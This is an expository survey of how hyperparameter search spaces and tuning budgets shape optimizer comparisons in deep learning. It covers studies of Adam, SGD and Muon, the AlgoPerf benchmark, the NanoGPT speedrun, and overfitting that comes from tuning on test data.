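The guarantee relies on a setting that the researcher controls, so it does not transfer directly to models. RESCAL includes DistMult as a special case, but training determines RESCAL's matrices and may produce ones that overfit. DistMult's small lead over RESCAL in the 21-model study therefore does not prove that the search failed.

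Choi and colleagues then tested whether inclusion matters at practical tuning budgets. They gave each optimizer its own search space for each problem and ran 10, 50 or 100 trials, depending on the problem. On four problems, no optimizer did worse, beyond the margin of error, than one it included as a special case. The optimizers were about equal on a small photograph classifier, but on a Transformer language model Adam needed only 60% as many steps as momentum to reach the target error.

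They also repeated parts of earlier comparisons. On VGG-16, an image classifier, they used the code and learning-rate grid of Wilson and colleagues and also found that Adam and RMSProp, another adaptive optimizer, did worse than SGD and momentum. When they also tuned ε and the momentum fraction, all four optimizers had nearly identical test errors. On a language model trained on *War and Peace*, SGD did slightly better than Adam and momentum when they tuned only the learning rate. When they tuned everything, Adam did best and SGD did worst.

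The tie on VGG-16 is only weak evidence in favour of adaptive steps, because the final search for Adam used values of ε between 10⁶ and 10¹⁰, at which Adam is practically the same as momentum. The experiment does refute the claim that Adam must do worse. Tuning only the learning-rate schedule also removed the gap when the schedules came from a different family.

The best ε varied by ten orders of magnitude across the four main problems, but many optimizer papers had kept the default, and several did not report the value. Tuning ε can still change the result of a comparison. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which presents a method for tracing a language model's outputs to its internal parts, found that Adam with the default ε did worse than SGD when the parts were individual neurons. Tuning ε and the learning rate together closed the gap, with a best ε of 10⁻².

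In other cases ε hardly matters. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) varied ε from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁶ in a language-modelling experiment and got similar validation perplexity throughout. These values are all far below those at which Adam starts to imitate momentum, and the other settings had been tuned with ε at 10⁻⁸, so the result shows only that the exact size of a small ε made little difference in this experiment.

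### Ease of tuning as part of the method

Choi and colleagues chose their search spaces by hand after preliminary experiments, and they acknowledge that the effort this took is hard to measure. In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020) objected that a space chosen separately for each problem already contains knowledge that a new user would lack. They also argued that the best score an optimizer can reach does not show how hard that score is to reach.

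Sivaprasad et al. (2020) define an optimizer as an update rule plus a probability distribution from which a search draws its hyperparameters. Under this definition, the optimizer's inventors should supply the search space, and a poor one counts against the optimizer. Nobody had supplied one for SGD or Adam, so they estimated the distributions. They ran a wide random search on a set of benchmark problems, kept every configuration that came within 20% of the best result, and fitted a distribution to the values of each hyperparameter. They used the same distributions for every problem.

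They then ran random searches on nine problems and calculated, for each budget, the chance that each optimizer would give the best result on a randomly chosen problem. The four main versions they compared were Adam with only the learning rate tuned, Adam with all its hyperparameters tuned, and two versions of SGD with fixed momentum, one of which also tuned the learning rate decay.

At every budget, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to perform best. The SGD versions scored about 20% lower on average in small searches and about 10% lower in large ones. They did better on some problems, and with larger budgets they became more likely than Adam to perform best on a 100-class photograph dataset and on predicting characters in *War and Peace*.

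The search space for fully tuned Adam includes every configuration of the simpler version, so with unlimited trials fully tuned Adam could not do worse. In practice it remained 2% to 3% behind on average even at the largest budgets. For classification problems, the versions with fewer settings to tune did better on average up to a budget of 16 trials, probably because their search spaces were smaller.

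This study's search space also affected its result. Its distribution for ε stops at 1, far below the values that made Adam match momentum on VGG-16, and the study sampled ε and the learning rate independently. Full Adam might have done better with a wider range for ε and a search over the ratio of the two. Teja S and colleagues acknowledge that their distributions ignore relationships between hyperparameters. They describe the protocol as almost entirely free of human bias, but they estimated the distributions largely from the problems on which they later compared the optimizers. Using the same distributions for every problem limits the advantage this gives but does not remove it.

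### Fifteen optimizers and four budgets

By 2021 researchers had proposed more than a hundred optimizers for deep learning, usually with only the inventors' own experiments as evidence. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, tested 15 popular optimizers on eight problems, with four learning-rate schedules and four budgets. The budgets were a single run with default settings and 25, 50 or 75 tuning runs. For the last 25 of the 75 runs, they narrowed the search space to a region containing the best fifth of the earlier configurations. They repeated each chosen configuration with ten seeds, for a total of 53,760 runs.

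No optimizer was best overall. Adam was consistently competitive, but Nesterov momentum, a variant of ordinary momentum, often beat it on image classification, and RMSProp was strongest on character prediction. With 50 runs and a constant learning rate, tuning improved on the defaults by a median of only about 3.4%.

Trying several optimizers at their default settings and keeping the best worked about as well as spending the same computing time on tuning one. On six of the eight problems, the better of untuned Adam and untuned AdaBound, a variant of Adam, generally scored within the range of the tuned optimizers. Choosing between optimizers is therefore itself a search, and an author who tries ten of them on a new model has given that model ten trials.

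Schmidt and colleagues also tuned two of the optimizers a second time with new seeds. They sometimes chose a different configuration the second time, which was enough to change rankings on individual problems. They concluded that most new optimizers had added little.

That conclusion applies to the kind of search and the size of problem they used. They tuned three of Adam's hyperparameters and left ε at 10⁻⁸, so their Adam could not imitate momentum. Its weaker results on image problems therefore do not contradict the inclusion argument. They used the same learning-rate range, from 10⁻⁴ to 1, for all 15 optimizers, although they acknowledge that the right range can differ. They also left out Transformers, on which Choi and colleagues had found a clear ranking.

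### Hyperparameter deception

None of these groups was trying to favour an optimizer. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) studied how searches done in good faith can lead to opposite conclusions, a problem they called hyperparameter deception.

A small example comes from their appendix. They trained an LSTM language model on Wikitext-2 with Nesterov momentum and with ordinary momentum, and tuned only the learning rate, repeating each search ten times:

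| Learning rates tried | Better optimizer |
|---|---|
| 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | Nesterov |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | ordinary momentum |

Both grids look reasonable and treat the two optimizers equally. The long grid contains every value in the short one, so Nesterov's best learning rate was probably one of the five values the short grid skipped.

Cooper and colleagues also repeated the VGG-16 comparison, running each setting five times. With ε at its default, the results were stable enough to distinguish SGD from Adam, but the gap disappeared when they tuned ε. More seeds or a significance test would not have revealed this, because all the repeated runs used the same search space.

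"Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It" (2021) defines deception using an imaginary demon, borrowed from Descartes. The demon may run any allowed search with any seeds and delete any results it likes, as long as the expected computing time stays within a limit. A way of drawing conclusions is deceptive if, within that limit, the demon could lead a researcher to conclude that method A beats method B and could also lead them to conclude that it does not. The demon is the worst case, but ordinary researchers can reach either conclusion by accident, depending on which grid they choose.

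The proposed defence is to accept a conclusion only if no search within the time limit could have supported the opposite one. Nobody can run every possible search, so Cooper and colleagues give a practical version for random search. A researcher runs many trials, splits them into groups, draws a conclusion from each group as if it were the whole study, and reports the conclusion only if every group agrees. They prove that this protects against the demon if there are enough groups and the allowed search distributions are similar. The number of groups needed grows with the square root of the demon's time, so 100 times as much time requires 10 times as many groups.

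The condition that the distributions be similar is demanding. Suppose each group has 10 trials, time is counted in trials, and the demon can run 1,000. If the probability that two allowed searches give to any configuration differs by at most about 10%, the formula requires 17 groups, or 170 trials. If the probabilities can differ by a factor of 2.7, it requires about 1,485 groups, or nearly 15,000 trials, far more than the demon can run. There is no guarantee if one search allows values that another excludes, as in the dispute over ε, where one side fixed it at 10⁻⁸ and the other tried values in the millions.

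For their own test on VGG-16, they therefore looked for a suitable range by raising ε until Adam's results began to get worse. They then ran 200 trials per optimizer. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew 11 results at random and recorded the majority conclusion. Instead of requiring unanimity, they set a threshold for the share of rounds that had to agree. About 79% of the rounds went against the claim that SGD beats Adam, so the procedure rejects the claim at a threshold of 75% but reaches no conclusion at 80%.

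The defence guards against contradictory conclusions, but Cooper and colleagues say that it does not guarantee a correct one. The result also depends on the range they chose for ε, 10¹⁰ to 10¹², where Adam again behaves almost exactly like momentum. Their simpler advice may be more useful. They suggest extending each range until performance starts to fall, explaining how the ranges were chosen, and making narrower claims. For example, the claim that SGD beat Adam on VGG-16 with ε at its default and the original learning-rate schedule is consistent with all of these experiments.

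### What should "best" mean?

Much of the disagreement is about whether a comparison should report a method's best score, its score at default settings, or the score a typical user would reach.

Choi and colleagues come closest to judging each method at its best. This suits the question of what an update rule can do, since a method should not lose because someone searched the wrong range. They reject the seemingly neutral choice of giving every optimizer the same ranges, because hyperparameters with the same name can behave differently. Nesterov momentum, for instance, tolerates larger momentum values than ordinary momentum does. However, no one can be sure that a finite search has found a method's best score. Even a careful search gives only a lower limit on that score, and someone with ten trials may never get near it.

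Comparing methods at their default settings avoids arguments over how to search, and many people use the defaults. It also reveals real differences. In the comparison of 15 optimizers, Adam's defaults were often hard to beat, while those of SGD and momentum did badly. But the results depend on settings that the inventors or a software library happened to choose. Better defaults can change the result without any change to the method, as the new settings from the 160,000 policy-learning runs did.

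Teja S and colleagues and Schmidt and colleagues both assumed a user with limited computing power and no special knowledge of the problem. Schmidt's group argue that if an optimizer needs tuning but comes without good search ranges, its users have to deal with that flaw, so a benchmark should count it. This is reasonable for advising practitioners but harder to defend as a test of a new idea, because years of shared experience have produced good ranges for SGD and Adam, while the ranges for a new optimizer are only its inventors' guesses. Users also differ in skill, and an expert may find better settings in 10 trials than a beginner would in 100.

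These measures can rank methods differently even when no one has made a mistake, so a paper that calls a method better should say which measure it used. The typical-user standard is the easiest for other researchers to check, provided the paper states the budget and the search space. Full tuning is still useful for testing the search itself, because an optimizer that performs worse than one of its own special cases has not been tuned enough.

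Researchers still have to choose search spaces and tuning budgets for each comparison. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), a benchmark on models that generate data by removing noise step by step, uses a mostly shared grid for the learning rate, weight decay and a limit on gradient size, and adds the settings specific to each optimizer. Every optimizer gets 50 or 100 trials, depending on the dataset, so the trials cover the search space less densely for optimizers with more settings of their own. Each trial runs for only a fifth of the full training time, which may favour configurations that learn quickly at the start. Members of the groups behind two of the earlier studies later worked together on AlgoPerf, a benchmark that includes the tuning procedure in what it tests. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023).

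## Fixed tuning rules and open competitions, 2023 to 2026

The optimizer studies of 2017 to 2021 reached different conclusions largely because each group chose its own search spaces and tuning budgets. Since 2023, researchers have tried to stop leaving those choices to each group. Some have written tuning rules that every entrant to a benchmark must follow, and others run open competitions in which anyone can improve anyone else's settings.

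### AlgoPerf

Dahl and colleagues designed AlgoPerf to remove the conflict of interest when inventors control the baselines for their own algorithms. Comparisons by outsiders seldom settle which algorithm is best, because supporters of a losing method can always find fault with the set-up. They therefore invited inventors to enter their algorithms in a common contest. They point to image recognition, where neural networks became widely accepted only after doing well in high-profile competitions.

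An AlgoPerf entry is a complete training algorithm. Entrants choose the update rule, the regularisation and the order of the training examples, and must specify how to set the hyperparameters. The organisers fix the hardware, the network architectures and the datasets. There are eight base tasks, or workloads, covering image classification, speech recognition, translation, MRI reconstruction, click prediction and molecular property prediction. Each has three variants with modest changes to the model, such as a different activation function, to catch algorithms that work only on the exact published set-up.

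An entry's result on a workload is the time it takes to reach a target error rate on held-out data. The organisers fix the target in advance because training curves can cross. One optimizer may be ahead after an hour and behind after four, so an author who chooses when to compare them can choose which one looks better.

To combine the workloads, the organisers use a performance profile. For an entry s, ρₛ(τ) is the share of workloads on which its time was at most τ times that of the fastest entry. The score is the average height of this curve from τ = 1 up to a chosen limit. With a limit of 4, this is

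score = (1/3) ∫₁⁴ ρₛ(τ) dτ

With two workloads, an entry that is fastest on one and never reaches the target on the other scores 0.5, while an entry that takes 1.3 times as long as the fastest on each scores 0.9. The formula therefore favors algorithms that do fairly well on every workload. Each score also depends on the other entries, because a new fastest time on a workload changes the time that everyone else is measured against.

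AlgoPerf has two sets of tuning rules. Under the external-tuning rules, entrants supply one search space for all workloads, and the organisers run a limited number of trials from it, five per workload in the first competition. This is close to the proposal by Teja S and colleagues to count the search space as part of the optimizer. Under the self-tuning rules, an algorithm gets no outside trials and has to set its own hyperparameters during the timed run.

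Dahl and colleagues also built baselines from eight well-known optimizers, using tens of thousands of trials. AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the parameters, and NadamW, which adds Nesterov momentum to AdamW, both scored higher than heavy ball and Nesterov momentum. Dahl and colleagues attribute much of this lead to the difficulty of writing good search spaces for the two momentum methods, so the lead is weak evidence about the update rules themselves. NadamW did well on all eight base workloads and became the baseline to beat.

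The first competition drew 18 entries from 10 teams. Distributed Shampoo won under the external-tuning rules, training about 30% faster than a well-tuned baseline. Shampoo multiplies each matrix of gradients by other matrices built from past gradients, whereas Adam rescales each gradient entry separately. Under the self-tuning rules, Schedule Free AdamW was the only entry to beat the baseline, by about 8% on average. It was also about 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline on the seven of the eight base workloads that both algorithms trained successfully, even though that baseline was allowed tuning trials.

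### Defaults that need tuning

An algorithm without tuning trials depends on its default settings, which someone also has to find. *How Far Away Are Truly Hyperparameter-Free Learning Algorithms?* (Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues, 2025) used AlgoPerf to test learning-rate-free methods, which set the learning rate automatically during training. The methods did poorly when their other hyperparameters were fixed at the defaults from the original papers.

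Kasimbeg and colleagues then searched for configurations that worked well on all the AlgoPerf workloads at once. The best learning-rate-free methods improved a great deal but still scored slightly below a NadamW baseline tuned with a similar search. If the researchers had left NadamW at ordinary defaults, the learning-rate-free methods might have appeared better. Because the search used AlgoPerf's own workloads, both NadamW and the learning-rate-free methods might do less well on unfamiliar problems.

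MLPerf Training, another benchmark from MLCommons, the industry group behind AlgoPerf, also measures the time to reach a target score, but it compares the chips and software that companies enter. Whereas AlgoPerf lets entrants compete on how well their algorithms tune, differences in tuning would make it harder to compare systems in MLPerf. The rules of its closed division therefore fix the model, limit the choice of optimizer and list which hyperparameters entrants may change. During the review period after results are submitted, a company may adopt a rival's hyperparameters and run again. An open division drops most of these limits.

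### The NanoGPT speedrun

Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, runs a looser contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs until its cross-entropy loss on FineWeb, a collection of web text, falls to 3.28 (a perplexity of about 26.6). They start with a 124-million-parameter model and may change the network, the optimizer and the code. The shortest training time holds the record.

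Jordan's public code repository, *modded-nanogpt*, keeps a history of record times that began at 45 minutes. The next record, 31.4 minutes, came after a better learning rate and a change in how the model represents word positions. Jordan then introduced a new optimizer, Muon, and the time fell to 24.9 minutes. The earlier changes had saved more than twice as many minutes as Muon did, but a paper that compared Muon with the 45-minute run would have credited Muon with all 20 minutes.

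Muon takes the update that momentum would make to a matrix of parameters and orthogonalises it. Any matrix can be split into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. In language models, a few directions usually dominate the update. Muon evens out the strengths by applying this formula to each of them five times:

φ(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Muon changes the strength of a direction from 0.9 to about 0.68, and from 0.1 to about 0.71. The weaker direction would otherwise have had a ninth of the stronger one's influence, but now has about the same. Muon works only on the matrices inside the network, so AdamW still trains the input and output layers and the smaller parameters.

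### Jordan's case for competitions

Jordan argues that the research literature is full of optimizers that supposedly beat AdamW but that hardly anyone adopted. Companies spend billions of dollars on training and would use a faster method if they had one, so Jordan concludes that the research is at fault, most often because the AdamW baselines were poorly tuned. In *Muon in Modded NanoGPT* (Varun Srivastava, 2025), an essay by a holder of several speedrun records, Jordan says "I only trust speedruns" to explain the decision not to write a conventional paper on Muon.

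In a popular competition, the baseline is the previous record, which several people have already tried to improve. Competitors can also correct earlier mistakes, such as a poorly tuned optimizer. Muon's steps take longer than AdamW's, so if a better-tuned AdamW learned as much per step, anyone could set a record by switching back to it. Jordan reported that the next 12 records, by 7 researchers, all kept Muon. Readers don't need to trust Jordan's own tuning of AdamW, only that some competitors know how to tune it and want the record.

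This is good evidence that AdamW could not have won with a better learning rate alone. It is much weaker evidence about the size of Muon's lead, because once Muon had reached 25 minutes, nobody could earn a record by improving AdamW from 31 minutes to 27. In *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, the GitHub user flukeskywalker similarly argues that the best recorded AdamW time, about 31 minutes, could clearly be improved, and that it is hard to tell how much each change in the speedrun contributed. The project therefore recombines the speedrun's changes to build stronger ordinary baselines.

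The problem grew as the record fell to about 2.2 minutes in 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 recent changes to the model and the engineering, each estimated to save 0.5 to 4 seconds. With so many changes in one program, it is hard to tell from the final time how much any single change helped, and an optimizer may be winning partly because the other changes were chosen to suit it.

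### A track with a fixed model

The newer Track 3 removes much of this confusion by fixing the model and the data. Entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as initial parameter values, the learning-rate schedule and weight decay. They compete to reach a loss of 3.28 in the fewest steps, with no time limit.

Jordan's baselines from 26 April 2026 appear in *Leaderboard*, a log of results from AI agents working on the track:

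| Optimizer | Learning rate | Weight decay | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.0015 | 0.1 | 5,625 |
| Muon | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3,600 |
| Muon | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 3,500 |

Raising two of Muon's settings by a quarter saved 100 steps. The rows do not include the number of trials used to find each configuration, so the gap between AdamW and Muon could still reflect unequal tuning.

In May 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect reported that its AI agents had reached the target in 2,930 steps, after using about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU hours on the track. The AdamW baseline needed 61% more steps than Jordan's better Muon run and 92% more than this new result. But most submissions start from Muon, so much of the wider gap probably comes from effort that nobody spent on AdamW.

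*Leaderboard* invites people to submit better settings for AdamW, even when these do not beat the record. Rivals can use it to improve a weak baseline, which the main speedrun has no place for, but it gives them little reason to do so.

The track also needs a rule for luck. A single run must reach a loss below 3.275, which leaves a margin of 0.005. The rule for repeated runs should allow a smaller margin as the number of runs n grows:

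(3.28 − average loss) · √n > 0.005

Four runs would then need an average below 3.2775. The formula printed in *Leaderboard* divides by √n and reverses the inequality, so a single run at 3.279 would pass and one at 3.27 would fail. This contradicts the rule for single runs, so the formula is presumably a mistake.

### One small task

The speedrun tests one kind of text on a small and unusual network. Srivastava notes that the model in the main speedrun has fewer than 124 million active parameters. Ordinary weight decay hurt more than it helped there, but Kimi K2's developers found that Muon needed weight decay to beat AdamW over long training of their much larger model. Tuning only for the speedrun would therefore mislead someone training a large model. Entrants also choose their settings using the same validation text that decides the record, so some gains may not carry over even to other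 text.

Muon did carry over to large language models, and by 2025 the developers of two Chinese ones, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5, had adopted it. This answers the objection better than another speedrun record would, but it does not measure how much better Muon is than a tuned AdamW.

Competitors also need to agree on what counts as tuning. Dahl and colleagues discuss batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the signals inside a network and could count as part of either the model or the training algorithm. The boundary between tuning an old method and inventing a new one is equally unclear in the speedrun. One record combined a new learning rate with NorMuon, which adds a separate rescaling for each column of Muon's update. The record is evidence for an existing optimizer if NorMuon counts as a better-tuned Muon, but if it counts as a new optimizer, ordinary Muon is a baseline that may also need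 the new learning rate.

### How much tuning AdamW was worth

A 2025 study that tuned and compared 11 optimizers on larger language models found that tuning AdamW could matter more than replacing it. Paper Notes, a site that summarises research papers, reports that raising only AdamW's peak learning rate in the GPT-3 training recipe from 0.0006 to 0.008 made training nearly twice as fast. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the fully tuned AdamW. An optimizer 30% slower than tuned AdamW could therefore have looked 1.4 times as fast as AdamW with the old recipe.

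The new optimizers' advantage also shrank as models grew. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), some were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with under a billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Optimizers that multiply gradients by matrices, such as Muon and SOAP (a relative of Shampoo), consistently beat those that rescale each gradient entry separately.

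Earlier studies often gave every optimizer the same learning rate and weight decay, which would have distorted these results. The best weight decay for Lion, one of the 11 optimizers, was about 0.6, against about 0.1 for AdamW. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, the study's online report, also shows that doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value eliminated its lead over an optimizer called MARS, even though training remained stable.

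Muon's recommended use partly conflicts with this. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) advise that someone replacing a tuned AdamW should need to tune only Muon's learning rate. If that works, trying Muon would take few tuning runs. In Jordan's 2026 baselines, however, the better Muon run also changed the weight decay.

Training length can also change how optimizers rank. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* warns against comparing models partway through a run, because the rankings can flip as the learning rate falls. In one experiment that trained a 130-million-parameter model on 16 times the usual amount of data for its size, AdamW with Nesterov momentum beat Muon.

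The researchers tuned one hyperparameter at a time and kept the changes that helped. This procedure can miss settings that work only in combination, such as certain pairs of Adam's learning rate and ε. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) ran another standardised comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, because differences between published protocols made direct comparisons difficult.

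### Muon and AdamW with 23 candidates each

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, October 2026) compared Muon and AdamW in a small experiment that varied data, time and tuning budget separately. The researchers used two language models, with 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters, and a 2.7-million-parameter image classifier. They trained the classifier on two versions of a 100-class photograph dataset, one with equal numbers of images per class and the other with 100 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest.

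For each optimizer and workload, Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 configurations with one seed, in runs a fifth as long as the final ones. They kept the configuration with the lowest validation loss, averaged over the data processed during training, and trained it with five new seeds. Each pair of Muon and AdamW runs used the same starting values and data order. The researchers fixed every choice before they looked at the test data.

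Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs, which is four workloads times five seeds. The comparison by time was less one-sided:

| Workload | Average validation loss, equal data | Average validation loss, equal time | Test loss, equal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller language model | Muon better by 3.3% | AdamW better by 7.0% | Muon better by 4.8% |
| Larger language model | Muon better by 4.5% | AdamW better by 3.4% | Muon better by 7.0% |
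| Images, equal classes | Muon better by 17.0% | Muon better by 19.7% | Muon better by 11.5% |
| Images, unequal classes | Muon better by 22.4% | Muon better by 22.3% | Muon better by 26.0% |

The first two columns of results cover different stretches of training, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable. The winner on language clearly changed, though the larger language model was nearly tied by the end of the time limit. The researchers also chose every configuration for its performance at equal data, and a search that optimised for time might have picked different ones for both methods.

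Muon lost on time because it processed data at only 34% to 47% of AdamW's speed. Its optimizer steps took 56% to 70% of the training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW. Jordan and colleagues claim an overhead of less than 3%. Much of this difference in overhead comes from batch size.

For a matrix with n rows and m columns, where m is the smaller number, one round of Muon's formula costs at most 6nm² arithmetic operations. Ordinary training on a batch of B tokens costs about 6nmB. With T rounds, the extra cost is at most

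6Tnm² / 6nmB = Tm / B

In the speedrun, T is 5, m is 768 and B is 524,288, so the extra computation is at most 0.7%. Akhtar and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens and matrices with m = 256 or 384, which raises the limit to 31% or 47%. Even 47% is too little to explain why training ran at less than half the speed it did with AdamW. The rest of the slowdown may come from running many small matrix calculations inefficiently, but the experiment did not measure that separately.

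Akhtar and colleagues also show that results depend on choices outside the 23 candidates. In one run of the larger language model, using three rounds of the formula instead of five cut training time by 22% and raised the average loss by only 0.7%. The AdamW part of Muon trains 73% of the smaller language model's parameters. It used a learning rate of 0.0003 in every final configuration, although AdamW alone did best at 0.001 on that model, so a different rate might have changed Muon's result.

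To see what a smaller search would have found, they drew candidates at random from each set of 23 and calculated the expected regret, which is how much worse the best drawn configuration is than the best of all 23:

| Candidates drawn | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

With one random candidate, Muon's regret is about six percentage points higher than AdamW's. That difference is larger than Muon's lead on language at equal data, so a researcher who tried one configuration of each might well have ranked AdamW first there. On images, Muon's lead is large enough that it would still rank first. With ten candidates, the difference in regret is about half a point and would rarely matter. As in the earlier optimizer studies, these figures depend on which configurations the researchers included.

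The models are tiny by current standards, and all the runs used a single A100 GPU. The searches used one seed, so a search with another seed might have picked different configurations. Akhtar and colleagues say that their ranking by time does not extend to larger models or faster versions of Muon. Lingle's *AdamW or Muon?* compares the two optimizers on a much larger language model, with 4.7 billion parameters, and adjusts the number of steps to equalise training time. After trying five learning rates for each optimizer, Lingle got a validation loss of 2.243 with AdamW and 2.237 with Muon. The gap of 0.006 is barely larger than the 0.005 margin that the fixed-model track requires of a single run.

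## Picking the best of many variants on the test data, 2019 to 2026

Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun choose their settings on the same text that decides the record. Many researchers do something similar when they score several variants of a model on the test data and report the best one. A larger search finds better configurations, but the winner is also partly the variant that happened to suit those test questions, so its published score includes some luck. The more variants the researchers try, the more luck the winning score is likely to include.

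### Fifty equally good variants

Suppose 50 variants of a model each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions by coin flip, so each has a true accuracy of 50%. The number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 15.8, or 1.58 percentage points. For the best of 50, the constant in the earlier formula is 2.249, so the best variant should score about 50 + 2.249 × 1.58 = 53.6%. On 1,000 new questions, it would average 50%.

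The table shows how many points of luck to expect in the winner's score:

| Variants tried | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.1 | 1.6 |

Ten times as many questions reduce the luck to about a third. Going from 50 variants to 1,000 increases it by less than half.

Real variants usually differ in quality, so only part of the winner's lead is luck. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of σ_true, the test adds noise of σ_noise, and c is the constant for the number of variants, then

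luck in the best score = c · σ_noise² / √(σ_true² + σ_noise²)

If the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise in their measured scores has a standard deviation of 1.58 points, the winner should score 5.7 points above the average variant. Of that lead, 3.5 points are real and 2.2 are luck.

Real variants also give many of the same answers, which further reduces the winner's expected gain from luck. If the 50 coin-flippers gave the same answers to 800 of the questions and guessed independently on the other 200, that gain would fall from 3.6 points to 1.6.

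Choosing the winner on validation data keeps this luck out of the test score, but the researchers may still choose the wrong variant because the validation scores are noisy too.

### New test images for old models

Researchers often have no separate labelled test data. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, point out that the organisers of ImageNet and of GLUE, a collection of language tasks, withhold the official test labels. Many groups therefore tune their models and report scores on the same public validation data. By 2019 researchers across the field had been doing this with ImageNet for years.

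Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by the original procedures and ran existing models on them. Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old images went with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. If years of selection had mainly fitted models to the old images, the newer models' gains should have shrunk on the new images.

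Accuracy on the new ImageNet images was 11 to 14 points lower, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Lucky picks on the original test data are probably not the main reason for the drop. Accuracy fell by only about 3 points on another version of the new test set, made with a different rule for choosing images, so the size of the drop depends heavily on which images the researchers include.

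The dataset's size helps explain why the ranking held. ImageNet's public validation set has 50,000 images, so a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.19 points. The best of 1,000 equally good models should gain only about 0.6 points by luck, while well-known models often differ by several points. Variants within one paper may differ by only a few tenths of a point, so the stable ranking is less reassuring about them.

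Recht and colleagues say their experiments rule out the most dangerous form of this overfitting but not every form. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, also in 2019, found little sign of substantial overfitting in Kaggle competitions, although entrants could repeatedly check their models against a public test set.

### Overtuning

Even if nobody touches the test data until the end, a long search can settle on a poor configuration. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning. During a search, the current choice is always the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the difference between the final choice's test error and the lowest test error of any earlier choice. To compare different problems, they divide it by the largest improvement that the search had achieved:

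relative overtuning = (final error − lowest error) / (first error − lowest error)

Suppose a search changes its choice three times, and the four choices have these errors:

| Choice | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 21 |
| 2 | 18.0 | 18 |
| 3 | 17.0 | 19 |
| 4 | 16.5 | 20 |

The validation error falls at every step, but the test error rises after the second choice. Overtuning is 20 − 18 = 2 points, and relative overtuning is 2/3, so the search has lost two-thirds of its gain. If the last choice had a test error of 22, relative overtuning would be 4/3. A relative overtuning above 1 means that the final configuration has a higher test error than the first.

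Schneider and colleagues measured overtuning in the searches from seven published collections of tuning data. About 60% of the searches had none, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain. In about 10%, the final configuration was worse than the default or first one. These figures leave out the 38.5% of searches in which no choice improved on the first by more than 0.001 on the test data. Some of those may also have ended with a worse configuration, so the share among all searches could be higher than 10%.

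Overtuning varied a lot between collections. One had almost none, while in two others it affected more than half of the searches, and over 15% ended worse than they began. To find out why, the researchers analysed 14,400 random searches of 500 trials each, on ten datasets. With 5,000 training examples, the odds of some overtuning were about half what they were with 500. Cross-validation averages a configuration's score over several held-out parts of the data. With five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, the odds were nearly 40% lower than with a single validation set. Longer searches had higher odds, but the increase levelled off after about three-quarters of the 500 trials.

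Overtuning compares the final choice with the best earlier choice, which a researcher can't identify without looking at the test data, so these results don't mean that longer searches give worse models on average. In comparisons between papers, a baseline tuned with a large budget on a small dataset may still perform below its best, especially if it was tuned on a single validation set.

### Tuning on the test data on purpose

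Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of tuning on the test data. They tested eight models on each of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and the small synthetic MNIST-1D, and three GLUE tasks. For each model and benchmark, they repeated the experiment 30 times with new data splits and trained 30 random configurations each time, for a total of 36,000 training runs. From each set of 30, they picked the configuration with the best validation accuracy and the one with the best test accuracy, then compared the test accuracy of the two.

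The inflation averaged 0.08 to 0.18 points for the CIFAR-10 models and 0.7 to 1.6 points on MNIST-1D. It was largest on RTE, where it ranged from 1.3 to 2.8 points. RTE is a GLUE task with only 2,767 examples for training, validation and testing combined.

This inflation changed the rankings mainly when only one model was tuned on the test data. Tuned this way, 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival. When all the models were tuned on the test data, the rankings barely changed, with one pair of neighbours swapping places on each of two GLUE tasks. Resampling the 30 runs without any test tuning caused a similar number of changes. The best model stayed the same on all five benchmarks.

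Three models on RTE show both effects. The figures are average test accuracies:

| Model | Tuned on validation data | Tuned on test data |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 68.53 | 70.45 |
| ALBERT | 68.35 | 70.03 |
| BERT | 67.85 | 69.60 |

BERT ranks last of the three models in both columns, but a paper that compared BERT's 69.60 with the other two models' validation-tuned scores would rank it first.

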